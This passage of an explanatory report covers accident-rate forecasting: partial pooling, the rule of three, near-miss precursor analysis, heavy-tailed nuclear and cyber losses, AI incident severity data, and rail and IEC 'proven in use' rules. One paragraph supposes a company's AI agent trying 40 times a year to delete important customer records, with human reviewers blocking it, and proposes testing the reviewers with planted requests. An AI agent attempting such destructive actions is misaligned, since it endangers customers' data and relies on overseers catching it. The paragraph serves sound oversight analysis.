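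Combining everything has the opposite problem, since it hides real differences between groups. A compromise is *partial pooling*, in which each group has its own rate but an analyst moves it towards the average of related groups. Groups with little data move a long way and groups with plenty of data hardly move. For accident counts, a common formula is

estimated rate = (b × m + n) / (b + T),

where n and T are the group's own accidents and exposure, m is the average rate across all the groups, and b says how much exposure that average is worth. The table uses three invented railways, an average of one accident per billion train-kilometres, and b equal to two billion train-kilometres.

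| Railway | Train-km (billions) | Accidents | Own rate per billion | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no accidents | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Small, two accidents | 0.5 | 2 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Large | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.58 |

One of the small railways looks perfectly safe on its own record, and the other looks eight times as dangerous as the large one. Chance could easily produce such a difference between two railways with equal risks, so the pooled rates are much closer together. Analysts usually estimate b from the data. It is large if the railways differ no more than chance would explain, which moves every estimate close to the average, and small if they differ greatly, so that each railway mostly keeps its own rate.

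This approach suits European railways. PACTS, summarizing Evans's work on them, reports that accident rates differ significantly between countries, but that the estimates for many individual countries have wide confidence limits. It would therefore be wrong to treat all countries as identical or to take each country's own rate at face value.

Evans pools part of his British data in a simpler way. Of the 196 fatal collisions with road vehicles, only 14 happened away from level crossings. The estimated decline from these 14 alone is 3.5% a year with a standard error of 2.0 points, which is weak evidence that the rate fell. The decline at level crossings was 3.8% a year. Allowing separate trends hardly improved the fit, so Evans uses the same trend for collisions at level crossings and elsewhere, but different rates.

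Partial pooling would also steady estimates of the accident rate for turboprops in the Commonwealth of Independent States, which was zero in 2024 and very high in 2025. But it makes an unusually dangerous group look closer to average than it is until the group has had enough accidents to show the difference. With only two or three groups, the data also provide very little information about b, so the analyst is more or less choosing it.

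### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Many new systems have no accidents to count. An observed rate of zero is not a sensible forecast, but it does limit how high the true rate can plausibly be. If accidents happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of none during exposure T is exp(−λT). This chance falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so

95% upper bound on the rate = 3 / T.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If a lift has made 3,000 trips without getting stuck, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 trips. At any higher rate, the chance of 3,000 trips without a failure would be less than 5%. The one-in-1,000 rate is an upper bound rather than a best estimate, and the true rate may be far lower. With one failure instead of none, the bound rises to about 4.7 / T.

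British trains ran about 6.9 billion kilometres between 2008 and 2019 without a fatal collision, derailment or overrun. The rule gives an upper bound of 0.44 accidents per billion train-kilometres, or one every four years at 2019 traffic levels. Twelve years without such an accident were therefore compatible with one in 2020. Strictly, the bound should be a little higher, because the rule holds only if the period is chosen without looking at the results, and this one starts just after the Grayrigg derailment.

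When the acceptable rate is very low, the rule requires an impractical amount of testing. Aviation regulators want failures that could destroy a large airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, an engineer would need three billion hours without a failure. One aircraft would take more than 340,000 years to fly that many hours. All the world's large jets together would take about 38 years at their 2025 rate, which Boeing put at 78.3 million hours a year.

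Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered whether having several teams write the same program independently, and using the output most versions agree on, would avoid the problem. If each of two programs fails once in 10,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million uses. But if 1% of each program's failures are shared, they fail together once in a million uses. Showing that shared failures are rare enough takes as much testing as before.

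Shared failures had already appeared in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), who had 27 programmers independently write a program to the same specification and ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, and AI systems trained on similar data could similarly share weaknesses.

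Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using probabilities that express a state of knowledge. Someone who starts out with almost no idea of a program's failure rate, and then watches it run for t hours without failing, should put its chance of surviving another s hours at

t / (t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is therefore 50%. To be 99% confident of the next 1,000 hours, the observer would need to have seen 99,000 hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence, such as a mathematical proof or the record of earlier programs, could add confidence, but they doubted it could add enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

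These results may somewhat overstate the difficulty of testing AI, since few systems need to be that reliable and developers can run software tests in parallel. A developer who runs a million realistic, independent tests without a serious failure can put an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate per task, which would have been hard to do for an aircraft. But if customers then give the system a billion tasks a year, it could still have 3,000 serious failures a year. The tests also have to resemble what customers actually do, and developers have to restart the count after a substantial update to the system.

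### Near misses

Near misses are much more common than accidents, so they can provide evidence sooner. Since 2022, RAIB has described six incidents in which a train took a low-speed turn at a British junction much too fast. In the first, near Peterborough, the train nearly overturned, and an almost identical incident happened there a year later. Nobody died in any of the six, but RAIB's chief inspector warns that the absence of severe accidents "is not necessarily an indication of safety" and that near misses are probably under-reported.

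To forecast accidents from near misses, an analyst must know how often a near miss becomes an accident. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed a general answer in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. By that ratio, a factory that recorded 3,000 harmless accidents could expect ten that cause major injuries. Many safety managers have also concluded from the ratio that preventing minor accidents will prevent a proportionate number of serious ones.

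Heinrich's original records have not survived, so nobody can check how he got his figures. The larger difficulty is that no single ratio holds across different kinds of accident. Evans gives the numbers of people killed and injured in British train accidents over about 18 years from 1978:

| | Deaths | Major injuries | Minor injuries | Minor injuries per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers and staff | 159 | 550 | 5,774 | 36 |
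| Other people, mostly in road vehicles | 101 | 88 | 301 | 3 |

Applying the passengers' ratio of deaths to minor injuries to the second group's 301 minor injuries would have predicted about eight deaths, but there were 101. A train that hits a car usually kills someone in it, while a derailment often throws many passengers about without killing any.

Minor and serious accidents can have different causes. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken its improving injury rate as a sign that its refineries were safe. That rate mostly reflected accidents such as falls and cuts, and a drop in those does not make a tower less likely to overfill with flammable liquid.

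Comparing whole companies can be just as misleading. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found in *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000) that US airlines with more non-fatal incidents did not have a higher risk of passenger deaths and, if anything, had a lower one. One possible reason is that careful airlines report more of their incidents, as with the voluntary reports that NASA collects.

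Minor events are more informative when they involve the same hazard as the accident being forecast. Linda Bellamy (2015) studied about 23,000 serious workplace accidents in the Netherlands. She found that the proportion of fatal accidents varied greatly between hazards, but that minor and severe accidents involving the same hazard had similar causes. Incidents of trains speeding through junctions are therefore good evidence about the risk of a train overturning at a junction, but poor evidence about the risk from landslips.

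The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes this further in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which dates from 1979. Its analysts estimate how close the reactor came to core damage in each event, rather than using a fixed ratio.

Power companies must report many kinds of equipment failure and unplanned shutdown to the Commission. Its analysts screen the reports and enter each serious event into a risk model of the plant, marking whatever failed as failed. Everything that worked, or that the event did not test, keeps its ordinary probability of failure. The model then calculates the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that an event like this one would go on to damage the core. The Commission calls an event a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

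In the earlier example, a reactor's cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and its safety systems then fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the pipe breaks and everything else works, the conditional probability is 1 in 10,000 and the event is a precursor. If one of the two backup pumps is also broken, and the other has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the conditional probability is 1 in 100. The reactor is unharmed in both cases, but the second event is a hundred times as serious.

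Sometimes an inspector finds a fault before it causes any harm. If that backup pump had been broken for a year without anyone noticing, the chance of core damage from a broken pipe during the year was 1 in 1,000 × 1 in 100, or 1 in 100,000, instead of 1 in 10 million. The analysts record the increase. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The Commission estimated that the damage had added about 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage.

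An analyst can estimate the accident rate by adding up these probabilities and dividing by the number of reactor-years. For example, a hundred precursors, each with a conditional probability of 1 in 1,000, add up to 0.1 expected accidents. In its first report, in 1982, the programme used events from 1969 to 1979 to estimate a rate of 1.7 to 4.5 core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated about 0.05 per 1,000 reactor-years.

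Much of the higher figure comes from the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which counts as an accident with a probability of one. One accident in about 430 reactor-years is a rate of 2.3 per 1,000. The rest comes largely from a few very close calls, such as the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama. The estimate therefore still depends on a handful of events, but it includes near misses like Browns Ferry, which a count of accidents would leave out.

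The same reasoning works for the six speeding trains, although the answer depends heavily on the conditional probability of a fatal accident. If that were 5% for each train (an invented figure), the six would represent 0.3 expected accidents in about four years, or 0.075 a year. That would be more than two-fifths of the rate that Evans estimated for all collisions, derailments and overruns. At 1% each, it would be less than a tenth of that rate. In the British rail industry, RSSB uses such warnings in the Precursor Indicator Model to track the risk of train accidents.

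Precursor analysis needs reliable reporting and a model of the safeguards that can keep a failure from becoming an accident. Analysts cannot assign a sensible probability to a path to an accident that the model leaves out. This is a serious problem for a general-purpose chatbot, but less so for an AI agent that works behind known safeguards. For example, a company's agent might try to delete important customer records 40 times in a year, with a human reviewer refusing each time. If reviewers miss one such request in 20, the 40 near misses represent two expected accidents. The company could measure the reviewers' miss rate by planting dangerous requests among the ordinary ones, and would have to measure it again whenever their workload changed or the agent's requests began to look more routine.

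## Estimating how severe accidents are

The British forecast above divides the expected train accidents among levels of severity in the same proportions as past accidents. This is reasonable for accidents no worse than those already recorded, but it assigns zero probability to anything worse. To estimate the chance of a worse accident, an analyst fits a curve to the recorded harms and extends it past the largest. Curves that fit the record about equally well can give very different probabilities for the worst accidents.

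### Fitting a curve to the record

An analyst first sets a threshold, u, and ignores all events below it, because minor events often go unrecorded and an incomplete sample of them would distort the curve. The accident rate must also count only events above u. If the curve describes events that cost more than $20 million, multiplying its probabilities by the rate of all events would overstate the risk of a disaster.

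The next step is an *exceedance plot*, which shows the share of events that were worse than each amount. If 3 of 60 events cost more than $10 billion, the plot has a point at $10 billion and 5%. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances along them represent equal multiples. Many records of disasters fall roughly on a straight line in such a plot, which corresponds to a Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (u / x)^α, for x above u.

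The tail exponent α is the steepness of the line. If α is 2, events ten times as large are a hundred times as rare. If α is 0.5, they are only about three times as rare. For n events with harms x₁ to x_n, the usual estimate is

α = n / [ln(x₁/u) + … + ln(x_n/u)].

Suppose five factory fires cost $25 million, $40 million, $80 million, $200 million and $2 billion, and the threshold is $20 million. The natural logarithms of each cost divided by the threshold add up to 9.21, so α is 5 / 9.21, or 0.54. The standard error is roughly α/√n, here 0.24, so five fires provide very little information about how heavy the tail is. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, describe a similar method, the Hill estimator, which uses only the largest events and takes the smallest of those as the threshold. Analysts calculate it for many thresholds and look for a range over which the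 estimate hardly changes.

The main rival to the Pareto is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve:

P(X > x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ) / σ).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, and Φ gives the probabilities of the standard bell curve. On an exceedance plot, the lognormal bends downwards and keeps getting steeper, so it assigns lower probabilities to extreme events. The bend can be too slight to see over the range where most of the data lie.

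There is a mathematical reason to concentrate on the largest events. For a wide variety of distributions, the amount by which an event exceeds a high enough threshold approximately follows a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

The scale β stretches the curve and the shape ξ determines the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is like that of a Pareto distribution with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially, and if ξ is negative, there is a largest possible harm. An analyst can therefore estimate the tail without knowing how minor events behave, but the theorem does not specify how high the threshold must be. Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, recommend the lowest threshold above which the estimates stay stable. A lower threshold lets ordinary events distort the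 tail, and a higher one leaves few events to fit.

### When the mean is infinite

For a Pareto distribution with α above 1, the mean harm is αu/(α − 1). This grows without limit as α falls towards 1, and the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less. A real record always has a finite average, but Chen and Wang explain that when the mean is infinite, this average does not converge as more events are added. With α = 0.55, a record ten times as long typically has a largest event about 66 times as large, which makes the average harm per event between six and seven times as large. A forecaster can still multiply the base rate by the average severity, but the result will depend mainly on the length of the record.

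Chen and Wang accept that no accident can cost more than all the money in the world, but they defend infinite-mean models because these often fit the data better. Imposing a maximum loss makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on that maximum, which is usually unknown. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) adds that nobody can be certain that a real dataset comes from an infinite-mean model. The probability that a loss exceeds a stated amount is finite and meaningful whether or not the mean is infinite, so it is safer to forecast than the mean.

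Sharing the risk of such losses can also leave each insurer worse off. Suppose ten insurers each cover one plant, then share all ten independent risks equally. Sharing cuts each insurer's chance of a given very large loss to about a tenth if α is 2, but makes that loss about 2.8 times as likely if α is 0.55. Each insurer is now exposed to ten possible disasters, and a tenth of the loss from one may still be enough to ruin it.

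### The cost of nuclear accidents

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette applied these methods to nuclear power in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015). They searched published sources for events that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of damage, at facilities ranging from uranium mines to power plants. They found 174 events between 1946 and 2014 whose cost they could estimate. The cost includes destroyed property, emergency response, clean-up, lost production, fines and compensation, plus $6 million for each death, all in 2013 dollars.

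They estimated the rate from events that cost more than $20 million, using almost the same method as Evans, with the number of operating reactors as the measure of exposure. The rate fell from the 1970s, dropped after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and then stayed roughly level. They put this later rate at 0.002 to 0.003 events per reactor-year, or about one a year for the 388 reactors then operating. Since 1980 the rate in North America had been three times that in Western Europe. Part of this gap may exist because the search covered English-language newspapers.

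The distribution of costs seems to have changed around 1980, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

| | Before 1980 | After 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Events above $20 million | 44 | 59 |
| Median cost of these events | $283 million | $77 million |
| Shape of the tail | Falls off exponentially | Pareto, α about 0.55 |
| Events above $6 billion | 1 | 3 |

The estimate of α for events after 1980 stays between 0.5 and 0.6 for any threshold from $20 million to $1 billion, which suggests that a Pareto distribution fits well. Fukushima, at $166 billion, accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 events. The other 173 cost about $0.6 billion on average, and including Fukushima raises the average to about $1.6 billion.

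Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island prevented many moderate accidents but not the extreme ones. They also think that companies began to report more small events, which would lower the median even if safety had not improved. The two periods differ clearly in a statistical test (p = 0.015), but such tests are most sensitive to the middle of a distribution. The curves cross at about $6 billion, and above that the first period has one event and the second has three. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the evidence for a heavier tail is weaker than the evidence for a lower median.

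They also argue that the worst accidents are "dragon kings", events too extreme to fit the Pareto curve that describes the others. The evidence for this is stronger when severity is measured by radiation released than by cost. Four accidents released far more radiation than any others in the data, with nothing in between, as if accidents run out of control once they pass a certain point. But the statistical test for dragon kings in the radiation data used only 15 accidents, and Wheatley and Sornette warn that the results of such tests depend heavily on the curve the analyst assumes for ordinary events.

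### How much the curve matters

The table gives the chance that the cost of an event above $20 million exceeds $100 billion or $1 trillion, calculated from different curves. Wheatley and colleagues fitted the first three curves to the costs from all years. The last uses an exponent from an earlier study with fewer events.

| Curve | Above $100 billion | Above $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, all years (α = 0.43) | 2.6% | 0.95% |
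| Lognormal, all years | 0.30% | 0.02% |
| Two Pareto pieces joined at $800 million, all years | 0.34% | 0.05% |
| Pareto, after 1980 (α = 0.55) | 0.92% | 0.26% |
| Pareto, earlier study (α = 0.7) | 0.26% | 0.05% |

If α is 0.55, the chance that an accident costing more than $20 million also exceeds $100 billion is (20 million / 100 billion)^0.55, or 0.92%. With one accident above $20 million a year, an accident above $100 billion would happen about once in 110 years. If α were 0.7, it would happen about once in 390 years. Estimating α from 59 events gives a standard error of about 0.07, so the data after 1980 are compatible with values from roughly 0.41 to 0.69. The chance is 3.0% at the low end of that range and 0.28% at the high end.

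For the costs from all years, the single Pareto fits clearly worse than the other two curves, which fit about equally well. Those two give nearly the same estimates at $100 billion but differ threefold at $1 trillion. The lognormal gives events above the threshold a mean cost of about $2.4 billion, while the upper Pareto piece has an infinite mean because its exponent is 0.87. A hundred accidents are too few for any test to determine which curve is right.

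Wheatley and colleagues deal with the infinite mean by assuming a maximum cost per event. With α = 0.55, their formula gives an average cost per event of $1.4 billion if no accident can be worse than Fukushima, $4.0 billion if the maximum is ten times as high, and $11 billion if it is a hundred times as high. (They quote $1.5 billion and $5.5 billion for the first two, but those figures match their dragon-king version, and the labels in their table appear to be swapped.) Since there is about one event a year, these are also the industry's average annual costs. A forecaster who wants an expected cost has to choose a maximum, which can't be determined from the accident record.

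They also estimated a 0.5% to 1.3% chance that accidents in a given year would cost as much as Fukushima, depending on the rate and on whether they included dragon kings. The highest figure implies an even chance of another such disaster within about 50 years. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) lengthened this to between 60 and 150 years in the journal version of the paper. In *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (2016), they gave such estimates a standard error of about 50%.

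The costs are just as uncertain. The 2015 paper put Chernobyl at $32 billion and Three Mile Island at $2.8 billion. A later ranking, reproduced by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, keeps Fukushima at $166 billion but raises Three Mile Island to $11 billion and places Chernobyl above Fukushima, so Chernobyl's estimated cost had risen at least fivefold. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016), which uses a larger set of 216 events, attributes 84% of all the damage to Chernobyl and Fukushima. The exponent barely moved, at 0.5 to 0.6, because it depends on the logarithms of the costs, but the higher estimate for Chernobyl raised the number of accidents above $100 billion from one to two without any new accident.

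### The INES scale

Wheatley and colleagues measured severity in money because they distrust the official measure, the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs the scale, grades events from 1 to 7, with each level meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Only 72 of the 174 events had a score, including 74% of those in Western Europe but 20% of those in North America. Wheatley and colleagues also complain that the IAEA does not publish a historical database of scores, and that both promoting and regulating nuclear energy could affect its objectivity.

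Each extra level on the International Nuclear Event Scale was associated with about 2.7 times the cost, not ten times. Events at levels 3 and 4 had similar costs. Fukushima would have needed a score of 10.6 to fit the overall pattern, but the scale stops at 7.

Some of this criticism is unfair because, as Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge, the IAEA never meant INES to measure financial losses. The scale's upper limit is a more serious problem for forecasters. Like the European rail index that caps the number of victims, INES gives the same score to disasters of very different sizes, and these disasters determine the tail of the severity distribution.

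INES also underrates near misses. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* that an event that narrowly avoided becoming a major accident can score at most 3, while one that kills a single worker scores 4. They argue that a near miss with a one in ten chance of becoming a level 7 disaster would be at level 6 if rated by its expected severity.

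### Objections and later estimates

Statistical studies of nuclear accidents nearly always find a higher risk than the industry's probabilistic assessments do. In 2015, Wheatley and colleagues set out nuclear risk analysts' objections to such studies. The analysts argue that many of the assessments deliberately cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant, so nobody should compare them with a record that includes accidents caused by tsunamis. Some experts add that every reactor is different, so an average over all of them does not describe any single reactor.

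Another objection is that the industry changes its reactors after each accident, so the next accident will happen at a plant unlike those in the record. The Windscale fire of 1957 led engineers to put several barriers between the fuel and the outside world, and Three Mile Island led to simulators of each plant's control room. After Fukushima, designers began planning to cool reactors through a long power cut.

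Wheatley and colleagues answer that drivers and companies also learn from accidents, yet insurers still find stable patterns in their losses. This is a fair reply about how often accidents happen, since an analyst can fit a rate that falls over time. It is less convincing about severity, because a change that removed the worst outcomes would not show up in the data for decades. They concede that the record is too short to judge whether the reforms after Fukushima worked.

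Wheatley and Sornette later worked with nuclear engineers and reached a more favourable view. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, added up the conditional probabilities of core damage in US near misses, the method described in the previous section. The estimated rate of core damage fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to less than one in 10,000 reactor-years, which is close to the industry's own figures. They then took one in 10,000 as a cautious rate for Western reactors and $100 billion as a rough average cost:

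1/10,000 × $100 billion = $10 million per reactor-year.

For a reactor that produces ten billion kilowatt-hours a year, this is 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times less than the comparable cost of fossil fuels.

When the University of Sussex announced the earlier results in 2016, Wheatley called the risk "extremely high". But the expected cost had hardly changed. At $10 million a year for each of 388 reactors, it comes to $3.9 billion a year, which is within the range the 2015 paper gave for the whole industry. This cost looks smaller in the comparison with fossil fuels than it does next to the price of a new power plant, the comparison used in the earlier papers.

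The 2018 team still describe the risk as heavy-tailed. They consider their database of about 900 events much better than the earlier one, and it has since grown to 1,250 events in *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database*. In *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power*, Ayoub and Sornette (2022) again find a Pareto distribution, this time for the severity of near misses, with a separate group of extreme events. They attribute 95% of the risk to causes outside the plant's own systems, and calculate that designs that address these causes could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to one in 300 years worldwide.

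### Why tails differ between sectors

The worst accident on Evans's list, at Hither Green in London in 1967, accounted for 49 of the list's 321 deaths, or 15%. Fukushima's share of nuclear accident costs was four times as high. Although one share is of deaths and the other of dollars, they illustrate how the largest event's share depends on α. When α is below 1, the largest event typically accounts for roughly 1 − α of the total, however long the record. When α is above 1, its share shrinks as the record grows.

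The frequency of British train accidents falls faster as the death toll rises. The exceedance plot has a slope of about 0.9 between two and four deaths, which would imply an infinite mean if it continued, and about 1.7 between four and ten deaths. These figures are imprecise because only five accidents killed ten or more people, but we would expect the slope to steepen because each train carries a limited number of people. Aircraft capacity limits deaths in the same way. The deadliest aviation accident, a collision between two jumbo jets at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people, and a worse one would need fuller aircraft or many victims on the ground.

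These limits apply only to the people on board. In 2013 a runaway oil train destroyed the centre of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec and killed 47 people, none of them passengers. Limits on deaths also do not limit financial losses. Chen and Wang collect tail exponents for financial losses from many studies, including exponents for some kinds of aircraft insurance.

| Losses | Tail exponent |
|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | 0.6–0.7 |
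| Cyber incidents | 0.6–0.7 |
| Fighting wildfires in Alberta | About 0.85 |
| Marine insurance, one French insurer | About 0.9 |
| Banks' operational losses | 0.7–1.2 |
| Earthquakes | 0.6–1.5 |
| Some aircraft insurance | 1 (default in a Swiss regulatory document) |

The cost of a nuclear accident depends on how far the contamination spreads and which places it reaches. Wheatley and colleagues note that New York and Zurich are each fairly close to a working reactor, and that losing such a city could cost tens of trillions of dollars.

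Cyber losses have a similar tail for a different reason. A hacker who has broken into a database can copy a hundred million records almost as easily as a hundred. Chen and Wang take their range for cyber losses from Eling and Wirfs (2019) and Eling and Schnell (2020). With an exponent of 0.65, about 1.1% of incidents that cost at least $1 million would cost more than $1 billion.

A forecaster choosing a severity distribution for an AI system should therefore ask what would stop a single incident from getting worse. The harm from a driverless taxi crash is limited by the number of people in and around the taxi, so road or rail accidents are a sensible source of severity data (leaving aside a fault that affects many taxis at once). An AI agent that can move money or change customer records has no such limit, so cyber losses are a better comparison, even if a taxi company runs the agent.

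### Severity data for AI incidents

Estimating the tail of the severity distribution from AI incidents themselves would be better. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the MIT AI Incident Tracker's severity ratings of 1,498 incidents. The ratings cover ten categories of harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm.

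Economists use the Lorenz curve to show how unequally a population shares its income, and summarize it with the Gini index. For each category, Giudici and colleagues counted the incidents at each of the five positive severity levels, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. They measured how unevenly the incidents were spread across the levels using a *Lorenz zonoid*, which extends the curve to several quantities at once. Environmental harm had the highest index, at 0.461, followed by harm to infrastructure, property, people's physical safety and democracy. Malicious content had the lowest, at 0.359.

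A high value means that most incidents have the same rating, usually the lowest. Giudici and colleagues say themselves that it does not mean severe harm. The index would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating, and the value for environmental harm is almost that high because the tracker contains very few incidents with serious environmental harm. Giudici and colleagues also calculated a simpler score that rises when more incidents have high ratings. For direct harm, this score ranks malicious content first and environmental harm last, almost exactly the reverse of the index's order. Their suggestion that the categories with the highest concentration may deserve closer attention is therefore hard to justify from these data.

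Neither measure gives a tail exponent, because the ratings are only ranks, with no set amount of harm behind each level. For direct financial harm, 10 of the 1,498 incidents have a rating of 5. If each level means ten times as much harm as the one below, an incident at level 5 is 10,000 times as bad as one at level 1, and the exponent is

ln(1,498/10) / ln(10,000) = 0.54.

This exponent is about the same as for nuclear accidents. If each severity level means only twice as much harm as the one below it, the exponent is 1.8 and the mean is finite. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the exponents differ only because of the assumption about the levels. An analyst could avoid this assumption by recording the money lost or the number of people hurt, wherever the reports give those figures.

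One published exponent for AI incidents comes from real quantities, but they are counts of news reports rather than measures of harm. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used software to sort 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. They fitted a power law with an exponent of 2.53 to the number of reports per incident, which averages 4.87 and which they interpret as a measure of media attention. A celebrity deepfake that causes no financial loss could attract a hundred times as many reports as a fraud that ruins a thousand pensioners. A forecaster who mistook 2.53 for the tail exponent of harm would therefore expect severe AI incidents to be far rarer than nuclear or cyber losses suggest.

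The figure may not even describe media attention accurately. The software compared each report with the 150 most similar ones in each of two searches, and grouped reports only if every pair seemed to match. The largest incident has 151 reports, one more than 150, so the search limit may have capped the size of the largest incidents. When Zhang and colleagues tried a looser grouping rule, more than 260,000 reports merged into a single incident.

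## How regulators and engineers test whether two systems are similar

An accident rate from one system is evidence about another only if the two are alike in the ways that affect safety. Regulators must judge whether they are when a company asks them to approve a new product because it resembles an old one, and several industries have written rules for making that judgment. Engineers got the comparison wrong in two well-documented failures, one of a rocket and one of a radiotherapy machine.

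### Reference systems in EU rail law

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), as amended in 2015, applies when a company makes a significant change to a railway. The company must show that it has reduced the risk from each hazard to an acceptable level. It can do this by following a recognised code of practice, estimating the risk explicitly, or comparing the changed system with a *reference system*, one that has already proved acceptably safe in use.

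Under point 2.4 of Annex I, a reference system must meet four conditions:

- Its use has shown an acceptable level of safety, and it would still qualify for approval in the country making the change.
- It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
- It operates under similar operational conditions.
- It operates under similar environmental conditions.

A reference system must qualify for approval today, which rules out some systems with excellent records. A signalling system that had run for fifty years without an accident could not serve as a reference if it fell short of current rules.

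Suppose an operator wants to fit a new fleet with the same automatic doors as its suburban trains. The two fleets must have similar interfaces, such as the signal that tells the driver the doors are closed. They must also have similar operational conditions, such as how crowded the trains get and how often they stop, and similar environmental conditions, such as ice and heat. If they do, the risks that the suburban trains cover count as acceptable. The operator can then base the safety requirements for the new doors on the old doors' safety analyses or accident record, and must record those requirements in a register of hazards. An independent assessor then checks the work.

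If the new trains will also stop at curved platforms, where the driver cannot see every door, the operator must show that the new trains are still at least as safe as the old ones. It could do this with a code of practice, an explicit risk estimate or a second reference system, such as another fleet that already serves curved platforms. If it can't, it has to add safety measures, such as cameras along the train.

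The comparison can cover one hazard, several or all. The suburban trains might remain a good reference for doors that jam in icy weather, even though they provide little evidence about the risk to passengers the driver cannot see. Forecasters can also compare systems one hazard at a time, because an accident record may be strong evidence about one kind of failure and worthless for another.

The regulation does not define "similar" or set a minimum amount of use, so it leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment. It is stricter when a company wants a new assessor to accept an earlier assessment of the same system. The company must then show that the functional, operational and environmental conditions are the same, not just similar.

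### Software that is "proven in use"

Standards for software and electronics set minimum amounts of use. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic systems that keep equipment safe, such as a controller that shuts down an overheating boiler. Engineers usually comply by following its rules for developing such systems. If they did not build a component that way, they can instead argue that it is "proven in use".

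Under IEC (2000), a component has enough field experience only if its specification has not changed and it has been used in ten systems in different applications, with 100,000 operating hours and at least a year of service. The supplier or user must document the exact version, the hours and the procedure for detecting faults. Only functions that the component has performed count. If a device contains a routine that checks for broken hardware, and no hardware has ever broken, its record provides no evidence that the routine works.

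Engineers need far more hours of operation without failure to claim a particular failure rate. The standard has four *safety integrity levels*, each ten times as demanding as the one below. For software that runs continuously, an annex lists how many hours it must have run without failure to meet each level.

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures allowed | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
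|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10 per million hours | 3 million |
| 2 | 1–10 per 10 million hours | 30 million |
| 3 | 1–10 per 100 million hours | 300 million |
| 4 | 1–10 per billion hours | 3 billion |

These figures come from applying the rule of three to the lowest failure rate in each band. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies it to the highest rate, so it requires only a tenth of the hours. The paper describes a client who has about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to claim level 3. That is more than three times the hours that the paper's table requires, but only a third of what the IEC's table requires.

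Carmakers use a related standard, ISO 26262, which accepts less certainty. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains the difference. If a component has had no failures,

hours needed = −ln(1 − confidence level) / highest acceptable failure rate.

For a limit of one failure per 10 million hours, this gives 30 million hours at the IEC's 95% confidence level and 12 million at ISO's 70%. A component whose true failure rate is at the limit therefore has a 30% chance of passing ISO's test, and one with twice that rate has a 9% chance.

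The hours can come from many units at once, so 10,000 cars driven for 1,200 hours each would be enough. Analog Devices questions whether this is equivalent to running fewer units for longer. A fault that appears only after 2,000 hours, for example, would not show up in any of those cars.

Both standards also set rules for changes. The IEC lets engineers add up operating hours from several sites only if the new system uses an identical version of the software, with a similar mix of inputs and an effective system for reporting failures. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also requires an impact analysis of any differences between the old and new operating environments. According to Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software*, engineers may use a proven component only for the functions and interfaces that meet the standard's requirements. In the car standard's worked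 example (ISO, 2012), an analysis of changes comes before the target for proven use.

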